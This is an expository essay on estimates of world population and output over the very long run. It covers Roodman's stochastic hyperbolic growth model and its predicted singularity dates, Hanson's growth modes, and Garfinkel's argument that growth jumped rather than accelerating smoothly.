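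The economist Bradford De Long had already tried another way of extending Maddison's figures, in a 1998 paper that Equitable Growth reprinted as *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.-Present* (2014). De Long took his population figures from Kremer and inferred income from population growth. Like Kremer, he made the Malthusian assumption that a population that barely grows must be poor. Between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, each extra percentage point of annual population growth was associated with about $1,165 more income per person, and De Long applied this relationship to earlier times. The reprint describes the procedure lightheartedly: "lacking data, we can make data up out of thin air." De Long puts average population growth from 5000 BCE to 1345 at 0.07% a year, which implies an income only about $80 above the level at which population would stop growing.

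Roodman rejected De Long's method because the relationship it uses comes from a period when incomes were rising above subsistence, and may not hold for the millennia when they stayed near it. He also found that the method implies income rose by about a fifth between 1 and 1000 CE, whereas Maddison later published a slight fall. This discrepancy is weak evidence against the method, since Maddison's figures for those years are hardly better founded.

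De Long also adjusted for new kinds of goods. He estimated that about three-quarters of the world's spending went to things that did not exist in 1800, so he multiplied the growth in income since then by four. This adds about 0.7 percentage points to annual growth for two centuries and nothing to any earlier period, which makes the recent acceleration look sharper. Roodman objected that goods also improved between 800 and 1800, by an amount nobody can measure. He left the adjustment out, as De Long did in one of his alternative versions, and his model gave broadly similar results with or without it.

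The problem behind De Long's adjustment remains. Asterisk's *GDP: We Really Don't Know How Good We Have It* illustrates it with the economist William Nordhaus's research on lighting. An average worker in 1800 had to work 5.4 hours to buy an amount of light that took less than half a second of work to buy in 1992. Maddison's method largely ignores such improvements. If other goods improved even modestly in the same way, American real wages rose by about 4,000% over that period instead of about 1,400%. Working backward from today's incomes at that higher growth rate implies that our ancestors' incomes were too low to survive on.

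The evidence for ancient incomes is also thin. According to Asterisk, all the figures for 1 CE in the latest release of the Maddison Project, which continues Maddison's work, come from one 2009 paper on the Roman economy. For the century that mattered most, that paper had only one wheat price from all of Roman Egypt. The economic historian Gregory Clark called Maddison's pre-1820 figures "as real as the relics peddled around Europe in the Middle Ages." He thought the medieval figures were much too low, because English laborers in the 1440s earned several times subsistence.

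Errors of this size affect estimates of very long-run growth less than one would expect, because the annual average spreads them over thousands of years. If average income in 1500 was really four times Maddison's figure, output grew by an average of 0.057% a year from 10,000 BCE to 1500 instead of 0.045%, and by 0.8% a year since then instead of 1.1%. Physical evidence also indicates that most people were poor. De Long cites studies of skeletons in which men in preindustrial farming societies averaged about 63 inches tall, against 69 inches both today and before agriculture.

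### Population and its common source

The early part of the series depends mostly on population estimates. For 10,000 BCE to 1400, Roodman used the *Atlas of World Population History* (1978) by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, which has more estimates for years BCE than comparable sources. He used Maddison's figures from 1500 and United Nations figures for recent years.

A longer version of the series goes back a million years, using three population figures that the ecologist Edward Deevey published in *Scientific American* in 1960. Each is a guess at population density multiplied by a guess at the inhabited area. For 300,000 BCE, Deevey multiplied 0.012 people per square kilometer by 85 million square kilometers to get about one million people. Roodman kept these figures because he had no better ones. A 1984 paper put the population at half a million for an earlier period, but the density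 and area it gives imply almost 10 million, and its author readily accepted that there was probably a mistake.

For later dates the published estimates agree surprisingly well, with world totals rarely more than 30% apart. Roodman attributes this partly to copying, since each author tended to adopt, adjust or extend earlier figures. Maddison used McEvedy and Jones's atlas extensively for the years before 1500, and Kremer used it from 10,000 BCE to 1900. De Long used Kremer, and Robin Hanson's rival account of growth, *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), started from a modified version of De Long's series. When two models of long-run growth agree, it may well be because both rely on the same atlas. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a research note for William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, found only two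 attempts to estimate long-run world growth that came close to best practice, De Long's and Maddison's.

Timothy Guinnane, an economic historian at Yale, wrote the fullest critique of the atlas. In *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (2021), which the *Journal of Economic History* published in 2023, he argues that most of its country figures for the years before 1500 are little more than guesses. Jones and McEvedy, a psychiatrist who wrote historical atlases for general readers, were open about this. They wrote that there was "really nothing on which to base any calculations" for northwest Africa before the nineteenth century, but they still gave figures for it.

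Guinnane looked for patterns in the numbers to work out how McEvedy and Jones had probably made their estimates. Population exactly doubles between 1 and 1000 CE in 35% of the countries with figures for both dates. Afghanistan has half the population of Iran at every date before 1900, and Kenya and Uganda have identical populations until 1800. Apparently McEvedy and Jones often chose a round growth rate, or used a neighboring country's, and calculated the population from that. They also estimated how many people a place could feed from the kind of economy they believed it had. An economist who uses their population figures as evidence of economic growth is therefore partly measuring what McEvedy and Jones already believed about that growth.

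Population estimates can be wrong even for well-documented countries. The atlas shows the population of England and Wales growing by 0.26% a year between 1650 and 1700, but historians who reconstructed the population from births and deaths found a slight decline.

Guinnane mainly criticizes studies that compare countries. A world total is safer in some respects, because if the guess for Poland is too high and the guess for Burma too low, the errors partly cancel. Errors from a shared assumption do not cancel, however, and McEvedy and Jones relied on one when they defended their world total for 1 CE on the ground that it "fits better on the sort of exponentially rising curve" that everyone expected. A smooth curve will fit the data well if the people who filled in the missing centuries had one in mind. Their assumption does not explain the acceleration, since exponential growth has a constant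 rate, but it does make the smoothness of the early record poor evidence that growth was smooth.

Guinnane considers one article's use of the atlas consistent with the spirit in which McEvedy and Jones offered their numbers. The article cites the atlas only to support the claim that population growth was close to zero until fairly recently.

### How far out the figures could be

The History Database of the Global Environment (HYDE), built to study how people have changed the land, at least attaches margins of error to its population figures. Roodman reports margins of ±100% for 10,000 BCE, ±75% for 1 CE, ±25% for 1700, ±5% for 1900 and ±1% from 2000 on. HYDE's compilers don't say how likely the true figures are to fall within these margins, so the margins are more a caution than a statistical result. Roodman used them to give the oldest observations about a third of the weight of modern ones.

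HYDE is no independent check, because Klein Goldewijk, Beusen and colleagues (2017), in *Anthropogenic land use estimates for the Holocene*, took most of their figures before 1950 from McEvedy and Jones, Maddison and one other book. Yet even with so much shared ancestry, it differs from Roodman's series by a wide margin at one important date. Roodman has 5 million people in 5000 BCE, and HYDE has 19 million, with a range of 2 to 36 million. The average growth rates implied by the two sets of figures are as follows:

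| Period | Population growth per year, Roodman's data | Population growth per year, HYDE |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 to 5000 BCE | 0.004% | 0.029% |
| 5000 BCE to 1 CE | 0.070% | 0.050% |
| 1 to 1000 | 0.046% | 0.033% |
| 1000 to 1700 | 0.12% | 0.09% |
| 1700 to 1900 | 0.48% | 0.51% |
| 1900 to 2000 | 1.4% | 1.3% |

In Roodman's data, growth becomes about sixteen times faster after 5000 BCE. In HYDE, it less than doubles, and it stays between 0.03% and 0.05% a year for eleven thousand years before rising sharply. The difference in the early record comes from one uncertain number, the estimate for 5000 BCE.

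Newer versions of these databases still have this problem. Our World in Data's *Population, 10,000 BCE to 2023* uses HYDE 3.3, which replaced the 2017 version. Brilliant Maps' *Population of Each Continent In 10,000 BC* shows that HYDE 3.3 puts the world population in 10,000 BCE at 4.5 million, with half in the Americas and exactly 810,851 in Mexico. Nobody could know Mexico's population that precisely, and the share for the Americas looks high for continents that people had reached fairly recently. The output series in Our World in Data's *GDP growth over the very long run*, updated in July 2026, goes back only to 1 CE and still relies on Maddison and the Maddison Project.

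Some conclusions hold despite this uncertainty. The ends of HYDE's ranges that give the fastest ancient growth are 10,000 people in 10,000 BCE and 406 million in 1 CE. Even with those figures, population grew by only about 0.11% a year, less than a tenth of the twentieth-century rate. With the opposite ends, it grew by 0.02%. Arithmetic also rules out anything like modern growth in the distant past, because growth of 1% a year for ten thousand years would multiply a population by a number with 44 digits. Someone who argues only that growth is far faster today than it was for most of history, and that its rate can therefore change a great deal, does not need good ancient data.

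Whether growth appears to have sped up steadily or in a few jumps depends on figures like the one for 5000 BCE, so Ben Garfinkel, a critic of the hyperbolic reading, looked to radiocarbon evidence. The estimate of B, the scale effect, also depends partly on the early figures. Roodman's results changed little when he scaled all the early figures up or down together, but that doesn't test for a large error at a single date. Davidson went further and left out the oldest data.

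## Roodman's stochastic model of world output

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that forecasts become more accurate when forecasters add an outside view, based on the statistics of past cases, to their inside view, based on the details of the present one. The inside view of the world economy is that growth will slow to 2.5% a year or less as population growth declines and poorer countries catch up with richer ones. Roodman wanted an outside view to compare with it, so he asked how the growth rate had changed in the past as the economy got bigger. His model has one variable, world output, and four parameters to estimate. He dated the paper June 2020 and posted it to arXiv in May 2026.

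### The equation without chance

Leaving out randomness, the model is

dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y)·dt

Y is world output, dt is a very short stretch of time, and dY is the change in output over that stretch. The first term represents reinvestment, the part of output that people put into machines, skills, children and research. If B is above 0, reinvestment raises the growth rate more in a bigger economy. The second term covers whatever raises or lowers output by a fixed percentage. If δ is negative, this is depreciation, as machines wear out and people forget skills and lose knowledge. Dividing by Y gives a growth rate of s·Y^B + δ, which is the hyperbolic equation with a constant added.

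If δ is negative, there is a threshold level of output, (−δ/s)^(1/B), at which reinvestment and depreciation cancel. An economy above the threshold grows faster and faster and reaches infinity at a finite date, while one below it shrinks toward zero forever. Output exactly at the threshold stays constant, but the slightest disturbance moves the economy onto one of these two paths.

### Adding random shocks

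Roodman had three reasons for adding chance. First, history is full of shocks, such as the fall of Rome and the Black Death, and when growth depends on the size of the economy, a shock affects all later growth. An epidemic that delayed the invention of the wheel by a thousand years would also delay every invention that depended on it. Second, his observations are very unevenly spaced, with 5,000 years between the first two and nine between the last two. A model that describes change from one instant to the next can handle both gaps, because the changes can be added up over any length of time. Third, he hoped that chance would make infinite output possible rather than certain.

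Ordinary calculus describes smooth paths, so he turned to the version that Kiyosi Itô developed in the mid-twentieth century for random ones, which economists also use to price stock options. The full equation is

dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y)·dt + σ·√(Y·Y^(1+B))·dW

W is a Wiener process, a continuous random walk whose variance after t years is t. dW is its movement in an instant, which is as likely to be up as down. The fourth estimated number, σ, scales the shocks. The square root is the geometric mean of Y and Y^(1+B), the two quantities in the first part of the equation, so shocks grow somewhat faster than the economy. A typical shock, as a share of output, is σ·Y^(B/2).

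Every run of the equation produces a different history, which Roodman calls a rollout. Higher output raises later growth, so early good luck compounds and some rollouts get far ahead of the rest. He plotted twenty that start with output of $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE. Output reaches infinity by 3000 BCE in one rollout, and has not done so by 5000 CE in others.

### A countdown to infinity

Most random equations of this kind have no exact solution. Roodman chose the odd-looking square root because it makes this one solvable by a change of variables. He replaced output with X = Y^(−B), which gets smaller as output grows. On a plain hyperbolic curve, X is proportional to the number of years left until the singularity, so it falls at a constant rate, like a countdown. Infinite output corresponds to X = 0. With the shocks included, the equation becomes

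dX = (b·X + c)·dt + √(2a·X)·dW

where a, b and c are combinations of the original four numbers. The mathematician William Feller studied this equation in 1951, and people in finance know it as the Cox-Ingersoll-Ross model. It has an exact formula for the probability of every later value of X, given the value now. Roodman could therefore calculate how probable each observation of world output was, given the one before it, and look for the four numbers that made the whole series most probable. Statisticians call this maximum likelihood.

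Chance does little to keep output from reaching infinity because, in the new equation, the shocks to X shrink with the square root of X, while the constant part of its decline, c, stays the same. As X nears zero, the shocks fade and X keeps falling. With Roodman's preferred estimates, X had fallen by 2019 to about 0.3% of its value in 10,000 BCE.

The change of variables works only if B determines how both growth and the shocks depend on the size of the economy, although nothing in economics or history connects the two. Roodman warns that this may cause the model to misjudge how random economic history has been. Using a single variable is another limitation. Income per person barely changed for thousands of years, and the usual Malthusian explanation, that population growth used up the gains from better technology, takes two variables to describe.

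### Kremer's regressions and the simulation test

Kremer had already estimated an equation of this type for population. In his simplest test, he fitted a straight line relating the population growth rate to population size, using 37 periods between a million BCE and 1990. Growth was 0.52 percentage points a year faster for each additional billion people (standard error 0.03), and the line passed almost exactly through zero, as his theory predicts. If technology had improved at a pace unrelated to population, the slope would have been zero. Using only the periods after 200 BCE gave nearly the same slope, 0.54, but using eleven evenly spaced periods raised it to 1.11.

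The line accounts for 92% of the variation in growth rates, but that figure depends heavily on a few recent decades, because every growth rate above 0.82% comes from 1900 or later. Kremer also compared parts of the world that had no contact with each other. Those with more land, and therefore more people to begin with, had faster technological change. This is useful additional evidence because it doesn't depend on the world's population and growth rate having risen together over time.

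A straight line through zero assumes that B is 1. Kremer estimated B with nonlinear least squares, which picks the curve with the smallest sum of squared gaps between predicted and actual growth. Roodman cites two of Kremer's estimates, 1.03 and, for data ending in 1960, 1.22 (standard error 0.11).

Roodman objects that least squares is inconsistent when growth depends on size. If growth over any five years equals the curve's prediction plus an independent random error, a lucky first five years leaves a larger population, which then grows faster in the next five. The ten-year errors therefore follow a more complicated, lopsided pattern, but least squares assumes that growth over ten years also equals the prediction plus a simple error. These assumptions can't both be true, and the method probably underestimates how often extreme outcomes occur.

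To see how much this matters, he generated 10,000 artificial histories from his own equation, with B set at 0.552. Each began at $1.6 billion and ran in steps of a tenth of a year until output reached $100 trillion or 25,000 years had passed. He took 36 observations from each, spaced like the real ones, and applied both methods:

| | Least squares | Maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the method found an answer | 98.8% | 97.1% |
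| Average error in B | +0.019 | −0.0008 |
| Standard deviation of the estimates of B | 0.136 | 0.05 |

Maximum likelihood was nearly three times as precise. Roodman acknowledges that theory guarantees this advantage when the data come from the equation the method assumes, so the test measures the size of the advantage but can't establish that real history followed that equation.

When Roodman fitted his own model to population, he got a B of 0.56, about half of Kremer's 1.03. The difference is more than three times the scatter of the least-squares estimates in the simulation and far larger than their average error. Roodman and Kremer used somewhat different periods and weights, which may explain part of it. Population history may also fit neither equation well, in which case different methods can give very different answers.

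### The preferred estimates

Roodman's preferred fit uses data from 10,000 BCE onward, with one observation per decade after 1950, and gives a B of 0.55. A standard test decisively rejects a model of exponential growth with random shocks (the same equation with s set to zero). The estimated depreciation rate is about 0.003% a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. That would be implausibly low for machines or skills, but Roodman suggests that a very low rate makes sense if the stock of ideas is what matters in the long run.

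Starting from output in 2019, half of all paths reach infinity by 2047. The 95% confidence range for that median is 2031 to 2063. The chance that a path never reaches infinity is about 10^−69.

When Roodman ran 10,000 simulations of the preferred fit from 10,000 BCE, actual output stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated paths. This is a fairly weak test, though, because he had chosen the model's four parameters to match the same series, and the simulated paths spread out over thousands of years. In half of them, output reaches infinity by 1527. Roodman calls the model "the best statistical representation I have seen of world economic history", but jokes that this distinction is worth little.

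The estimates look less realistic when one works out what they imply for growth in a single year:

| Year | Output (billions of 1990 dollars) | Average growth implied by the fit | Standard deviation of one year's growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 1.6 | 0.016% | 0.5 points |
| 1 CE | 78 | 0.16% | 1.5 points |
| 1500 | 274 | 0.32% | 2.2 points |
| 1820 | 741 | 0.56% | 2.8 points |
| 2019 | 73,640 | 7.1% | 10 points |

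With the figures in the last row, world output would fall in about one year out of four. In Roodman's annual data it fell only once after 1950, by 0.7% in 2009. The fitted model makes the modern economy look far more erratic than it is. Roodman had warned that the tied form of the shocks might cause this kind of error.

The average growth of 7.1% is also more than twice the actual rate of about 3%. The model predicts the future from the level of output alone and ignores the current growth rate, which is why the singularity comes so early. A hyperbolic curve with the same B that passed through today's output at today's growth rate would reach infinity around 2080.

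### Other samples and altered data

Roodman fitted the model to four versions of the output series. Two go back a million years, using Deevey's three very early population estimates, and two start in 10,000 BCE. Within each pair, one version has annual data after 1950 and the other has mostly one observation per decade.

| Data | B (standard error) | Median singularity date from 2019 | Chance of never exploding, from the first observation | Chance of never exploding, from 2019 |
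|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 1,000,000 BCE, annual after 1950 | 0.52 (0.03) | 2060 | 98% | 5 × 10^−139 |
| From 1,000,000 BCE, by decade after 1950 | 0.63 (0.04) | 2041 | 61% | 7 × 10^−44 |
| From 10,000 BCE, annual after 1950 | 0.43 (0.04) | 2073 | 15% | 4 × 10^−154 |
| From 10,000 BCE, by decade after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 (0.05) | 2047 | 2 × 10^−10 | 8 × 10^−70 |

Roodman only mildly prefers the last version. He starts in 10,000 BCE because people developed language some 40,000 to 50,000 years ago, and ideas have spread differently ever since. He uses decades because annual figures include booms and recessions that soon reverse. The model assumes that the next change depends only on the current level of output, so it treats a temporary boom as permanent progress and the slump after it as evidence that growth doesn't rise with size. This argument is reasonable, but using decades has a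 large effect, moving the date forward by 26 years in the series that starts in 10,000 BCE.

The fit in the top row gives a 98% chance of never taking off because depreciation outweighs reinvestment whenever output is below $77 million a year, and the series begins at $50 million. Of 99 rollouts that Roodman plotted, one eventually exploded and the rest dwindled. Taken literally, this would mean that humanity was extremely lucky to survive. Roodman points out that only a lucky species could be around to make the calculation, so the result doesn't contradict our existence. His other explanation, which is easier to believe, is that the model is incomplete. When a hunter-gatherer population shrinks, the survivors have more food per person and their numbers can recover, but a model with one variable has no such mechanism.

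The model does worse with other series. Roodman thinks it suits world population less well than output, and its median singularity date for population is 2175, with a standard error of 48 years. That date is presumably later because birth rates have fallen. The median date is 2028 for average income and 2065 for income in France, which he used to represent the most advanced economies. But if he starts the two income models at the beginning of their data, the median path reaches infinity before 6600 BCE, so their dates deserve little weight.

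Errors in the ancient data have only a modest effect if they all point the same way. Roodman reran the preferred fit after cutting the output figure for 10,000 BCE to 37% of its original value, with smaller cuts for later dates and almost none for recent ones. B fell to 0.49 and the date moved to 2050. Raising the figures by corresponding factors, up to 2.7 times for the earliest, gave a B of 0.62 and a date of 2043. He also tried De Long's output series, which ends in 2000. It gave a date of 2022, compared with 2031 for Roodman's own series cut off at the same year.

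With data up to 2000, the model's median singularity date is 2031. The preferred estimate, which uses data up to 2019, puts it at 2047, sixteen years later.

Roodman considered fitting the model separately to regions that had little contact before 1500, which would have provided more independent tests, but the data were not good enough. Eurasia dominates the world total throughout, so a separate Eurasian series adds little to the world series. For the Americas, his source has only seven population estimates before European contact.

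### Testing the fit with quantiles

The model predicts a range of outcomes for each date, so Roodman tested it by checking where in that range each observation fell. An observation at the 95th percentile, for example, is higher than 95% of the outcomes that the model predicts from the previous observation. If the model is right, the percentiles should be spread evenly between 0 and 100, and knowing one should not help predict the next.

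Both versions with annual data failed the tests for even spread and independence. The preferred fit passed the test for even spread, though Roodman cautions that it may have passed only because 35 observations are too few to reveal a problem. It failed the test for independence because high positions tended to follow high ones and low positions tended to follow low ones.

He then made the test harder by re-estimating the model for each date using only earlier data. For 1820, he fitted the model to the series up to 1700 and simulated the following 120 years many times. Actual output in 1820, $741 billion, was at the 95th percentile of the simulations. The observations for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, even though the fits for those dates included the earlier growth. If the model were right, any given three consecutive observations would all be above the 90th percentile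 about one time in a thousand. After 1913 the percentiles drift down, and the four since 1990 are low.

The quantile test counts against the idea that the industrial revolution was just another fluctuation in a steady process, and Roodman himself says that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past, although he finds that the agricultural and industrial revolutions look like small ripples around a straight line on a graph with suitably stretched axes. B describes how growth has risen with output on average over twelve thousand years, but the model leaves out something that made growth speed up so suddenly after 1700.

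### What a chance of 10^−69 measures

The model's probability of 10^−69 that growth never explodes follows from the form of its equation, so it is weaker evidence for an explosion than it appears. In the model, output must eventually either reach infinity or decay toward zero. In the preferred fit, depreciation outweighs reinvestment only when output is below $69 million a year, about a millionth of its 2019 level. The probability is therefore roughly the chance that random shocks alone would wipe out almost the entire world economy before growth exploded. The model gives no probability to steady growth of 3% or a gradual slowdown, because the equation doesn't allow either as a permanent state.

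The calculation assumes that the equation is correct. Roodman notes that even the graphs that allow for errors in the four estimated numbers leave out uncertainty about the structure of the model. That uncertainty is much larger than anything the calculation includes. Someone who is 90% sure that the model is right, and who thinks explosion and no explosion are equally likely if it is wrong, would put the overall chance of no explosion at 5%. Practically all of that 5% comes from the case in which the model is wrong, so replacing 10^−69 with 10^−20 or 10^−200 would make no noticeable difference.

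The population results show why such numbers shouldn't be taken literally. The same method puts the chance that world population will never become infinite even lower, at about 7 × 10^−83. Yet population growth has been slowing since the late 1960s, and the United Nations expects it to slow further. The results for the distant past are also unstable. When both fits use data by decade after 1950, leaving out Deevey's three rough guesses changes the chance that humanity would never take off from 61% to about one in six billion.

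### Roodman's reading of the infinities

Roodman doesn't believe that output will become infinite. Following Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who had fitted similar curves, he treats a singularity as a sign that a model is being used outside the conditions in which it works, and that a factor that could safely be left out before has become important. He then looks for what that factor might be.

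The model may predict infinite output because it treats innovation as a continuous flow that spreads around the world instantly. That may be close enough when growth is 1% a year, but not when it is 1% an hour. Allowing for delays removes the infinity, but output could still become enormous. In that case, Roodman thinks the most likely cause would be AI that can make and carry out plans as well as people do. He imagines AI systems compiling the economic statistics a century from now and counting the welfare of artificial minds as part of output. Another possible reason for the infinity is that the model keeps investment rates fixed, while people would surely change their plans if the world were changing that fast. A third is that it leaves out natural resources. The economy depends on a limited flow of energy from the sun and the Earth's interior, and when Roodman added natural resources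 to a version with several inputs, the explosion turned into a collapse.

Roodman concludes that "the human project is intrinsically unstable." Output might shoot up, crash, or do one and then the other, and he considers permanently steady growth harder to explain than either. This claim is much more cautious than a singularity in 2047, and it has a different basis. A collapse from the 2019 level is almost impossible in the fitted model, but Roodman takes the possibility seriously because of the simulation with natural resources and because of dangers such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI itself, none of which his one-variable equation represents.

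## Smooth acceleration or a few jumps: what comparative history shows

The growth rate of world output may have risen in two jumps, from a very low rate among hunter-gatherers to a higher one with farming and a far higher one after the industrial revolution, with no trend within each period. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy argued for a single jump. According to *How Sharp a Turn Did Humans Take in the Industrial Revolution?* (2017), a blog post that largely agrees with him, he thought conditions barely changed for most of history until productivity exploded in the industrial revolution.

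Everyone in this debate accepts that growth is much faster now than in antiquity, but they disagree about the millennia between the first farms and the first factories. If growth accelerates smoothly, it should have sped up over that period as the population rose, whereas if it jumps, the growth rate could have stayed flat or fluctuated.

### Hanson's exponential modes

Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, seems to have been the first to fit a model of this kind to the whole record. He added up several quantities, each growing exponentially at its own fixed rate:

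output = a₁·2^(t/D₁) + a₂·2^(t/D₂) + …

Each D is a doubling time, and each a is the size of that term at the starting date. The slow-growing terms start out large and the fast-growing ones tiny. The growth rate of total output is the average of the terms' growth rates, weighted by their shares of output. It hardly changes while one term dominates, then rises when a faster-growing term catches up. A term that makes up 1% of output and doubles every 15 years needs about a century to reach half of output.

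Hanson's version of De Long's series begins two million years ago with about ten thousand people. Four exponential terms fitted the 54 data points with an average error of 1.8%. The best simple hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004, had an average error of 10%. The comparison somewhat favors the exponentials, because four of them have eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola has at most three.

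One of the four terms had no obvious meaning. It doubled every 58 years, dominated only from 1730 to 1903, and seemed to serve only to make the industrial revolution gradual enough. Hanson therefore combined the terms with the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) formula, (x^a + y^a)^(1/a), which is ordinary addition when a is 1. The switch from one mode to the next is abrupt when a is large and very slow when a is near 0. With this formula, three terms were enough, and the average error was 1.7%.

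| Mode | Doubling time (sum) | Dominant from | Doubling time (CES) | Dominant from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE | 909 years | 4856 BCE |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | none | none |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The estimate of a is 2.4 for the change to farming, which makes that change sharp. Hanson attributes this to farmers and hunters competing for the same land and labor. The estimate for the change to industry is 0.094, perhaps because better farming freed workers for factories and factories made better farm tools. As a result, the industrial revolution is so gradual in the version Hanson prefers that it reaches its midpoint only in 2020.

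That version has not fit later data well. It implies growth of about 5.7% in 2020, the midpoint of the transition to 11.6%, when the old and new growth rates count equally. World output grew by about 3.7% a year between 2000 and 2019. Hanson's data include De Long's allowance for new kinds of goods, but adding that allowance to the 3.7% would close less than half of the gap.

### The forecast of a faster mode

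Each of Hanson's modes grew more than a hundred times as fast as the one before. In the CES version, the doubling time halved 7.9 times between hunting and farming and 7.2 times between farming and industry. He got a third ratio, 7.3 halvings, by comparing hunting with the evolution of animal brains, whose maximum size doubled about every 34 million years. Applying these ratios to the industrial doubling time of 6.3 years gives a next mode in which output doubles every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. In the abstract of a later version, Hanson gives the doubling time in days and writes that the evidence suggests this only "weakly".

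The close agreement of the three figures is less impressive than it looks, because one of them compares brains with economic output, and the same procedure applied to the plain sum of exponentials gives doubling times from under three weeks to four years. The dates for the next mode vary even more. If the industrial mode lasts for as much growth as hunting or farming did, its successor should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Counting growth slightly differently gives 2067 or 2075, and the comparison with brains gives 2072 or 2120.

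Hanson also tested what the models would have predicted from data ending in 1900. The sum of exponentials forecast a 35-fold rise in output over the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold rise. The CES version forecast only a 22-fold rise because it put the industrial midpoint at 2060, but its estimate of the industrial doubling time, 6.4 years, hardly differed from the estimate from the full data. Hanson concluded that the method is better at predicting how fast a mode grows than when it arrives. But the industrial mode was well under way by 1900, so the test doesn't show whether the method can predict a mode that has not yet appeared in the data.

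Roodman objects to the theory behind the equation, which, read literally, implies that the processes behind every later revolution were already running among our ape-like ancestors but were too small to notice. An industrial term that doubles every 15 years and becomes dominant in 1903 would have been about 10^−138 of its 1903 size in 5000 BCE, far less than one person's output. Hanson suggests a more sensible interpretation, in which a mode is impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology, or in which a larger economy gets more chances to discover one. But the date of a jump would then depend on the state of the economy, whereas the fitted equation depends only on time.

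Roodman also points out that a cascade of ever faster modes would lead to a singularity. If the two-week doubling time shrank by the same proportion again, the next doubling time would be about two hours, and the one after that less than a minute. Across Hanson's past modes, the growth rate rose roughly in proportion to output^0.9, so continuing the pattern forever would amount to hyperbolic growth in large steps. Hanson doubted that the series would go on forever, and expected growth to reach physical limits within a few decades of the next jump.

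### Garfinkel's test of the hyperbolic trend

Hanson had assumed that distinct growth modes exist and measured them. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, asked whether the early record shows any acceleration that would count against such modes. He tested the Hyperbolic Growth Hypothesis, his name for the idea that the growth rate tended to rise in proportion to the size of the world economy (B = 1) from the start of farming until the twentieth century. His alternative was a one-time change in the growth rate in the centuries around the industrial revolution.

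The usual regressions can't distinguish smooth acceleration from a few jumps. If there had been no growth before 1700 and steady 2% growth afterward, fitting growth against size would give a B significantly above 0, even though growth sped up only once. A fit to all of history mainly shows that growth is higher at the end than at the beginning. This weakens Kremer's regressions as evidence for a smooth trend, as well as the fit in AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, which implies a B of about 0.5 to 0.75.

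Garfinkel therefore fitted the equation to population data from 10,000 BCE onward, adding one later observation at a time. B was not significantly above 0 until the data reached about 1750, though it was significantly below 1. With data up to 1700, the confidence interval was roughly −0.2 to 0.5. When he gave longer periods more weight, B was significantly above 0 for most of the range, but mainly because of the single growth rate for 10,000 to 5000 BCE, which relies on the disputed population estimate for 5000 BCE. Without that growth rate, the result again depended on data from the industrial revolution.

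The interval from −0.2 to 0.5 includes exponential growth and ends just below the 0.56 that Roodman estimated for population. It is decent evidence against Kremer's B of 1 but very little evidence against a gentler acceleration. Garfinkel didn't claim much more than this, since he regarded many of the data points as close to guesses. He traced Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE to one speculative paragraph in an older book.

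He had doubts about Kremer's theory as well. Estimating one of its main parameters from more recent data may eliminate the prediction of hyperbolic growth, and his reading on the history of farming suggested that innovation contributed less to premodern growth than Kremer assumes. He concluded that the evidence fits a one-time transition at least as well as a long hyperbolic trend, and that there is less reason to expect an explosion than others had supposed. He also stressed how little anyone knows about premodern growth rates.

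### Radiocarbon dates from early farming regions

The most original part of Garfinkel's paper uses archaeological evidence that economists had apparently not examined before. Researchers radiocarbon-date human remains, charcoal and other deposits from a region, then count how many come from each period. After they correct for deposits that have since decayed or disappeared, a higher count suggests a larger population. This method doesn't rely on the population atlas that most of the other figures come from.

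Most of the published graphs show a large, short burst of population growth, which the researchers often attribute to the start of intensive farming. In many regions the population then stays flat or declines. Average growth over the few thousand years around a burst was about as fast as the usual estimates for the years 1 to 1500. Early farming populations may therefore have grown as fast as medieval ones, which would be hard to reconcile with a theory in which growth rises with population size.

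Garfinkel relied on the published graphs and summary statistics because reconstructing the population curves was too much work, and a more rigorous analysis by Alex Lintz was still under way. Christiano also distrusted the data because people probably leave a different number of deposits per person when they settle down and start making different things, so the method may be unreliable just when growth is changing. He had simulated smooth growth with random shocks and found that individual runs often look like two unrelated curves joined together.

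He also asked whether "intensive agriculture" has any definition apart from the population burst it is supposed to explain. Garfinkel was unsure, and gave about a one-in-three chance that the radiocarbon data provide almost no evidence about the dispute. Another difficulty is that bursts at different times in different regions could add up to a fairly smooth acceleration for the world as a whole.

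Garfinkel had also used genetic estimates of past population. A commenter explained that geneticists estimate "effective" population size, which reflects genetic diversity rather than the number of people. If a growing tribe wipes out a distant one, the total population may rise while the effective size falls. Garfinkel accepted that the genetic data probably couldn't show long-run population growth.

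### Why the industrial revolution might be a step change

In an addendum, Garfinkel explained why he leaned toward a step change even though the growth data are inconclusive. The economic historians he had read, including Joel Mokyr and Robert Allen, describe the industrial revolution as a break with the past. In Allen's account, expanding trade raised English wages, which made labor-saving machines worth inventing, and England had unusually cheap coal to run them. Once steam power and organized research took hold, growth became self-reinforcing and spread abroad.

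The Industrial Revolution was also very local. China had roughly thirty times as many people as Britain and was about as advanced, but it made negligible technological progress in the same period. Its population more than doubled between 1700 and 1800, which Christiano thought might be a sign that growth was accelerating there too. Garfinkel attributed the surge largely to trade and to maize and potatoes from the Americas, which grow on land too poor for rice or wheat. By one estimate, Chinese income per person fell by about a quarter between 1600 and 1840, and the industrial sector shrank by half. Christiano granted that the population growth looked like a blip, but still thought it reasonably likely that China would have industrialized within another 500 or 1,000 years.

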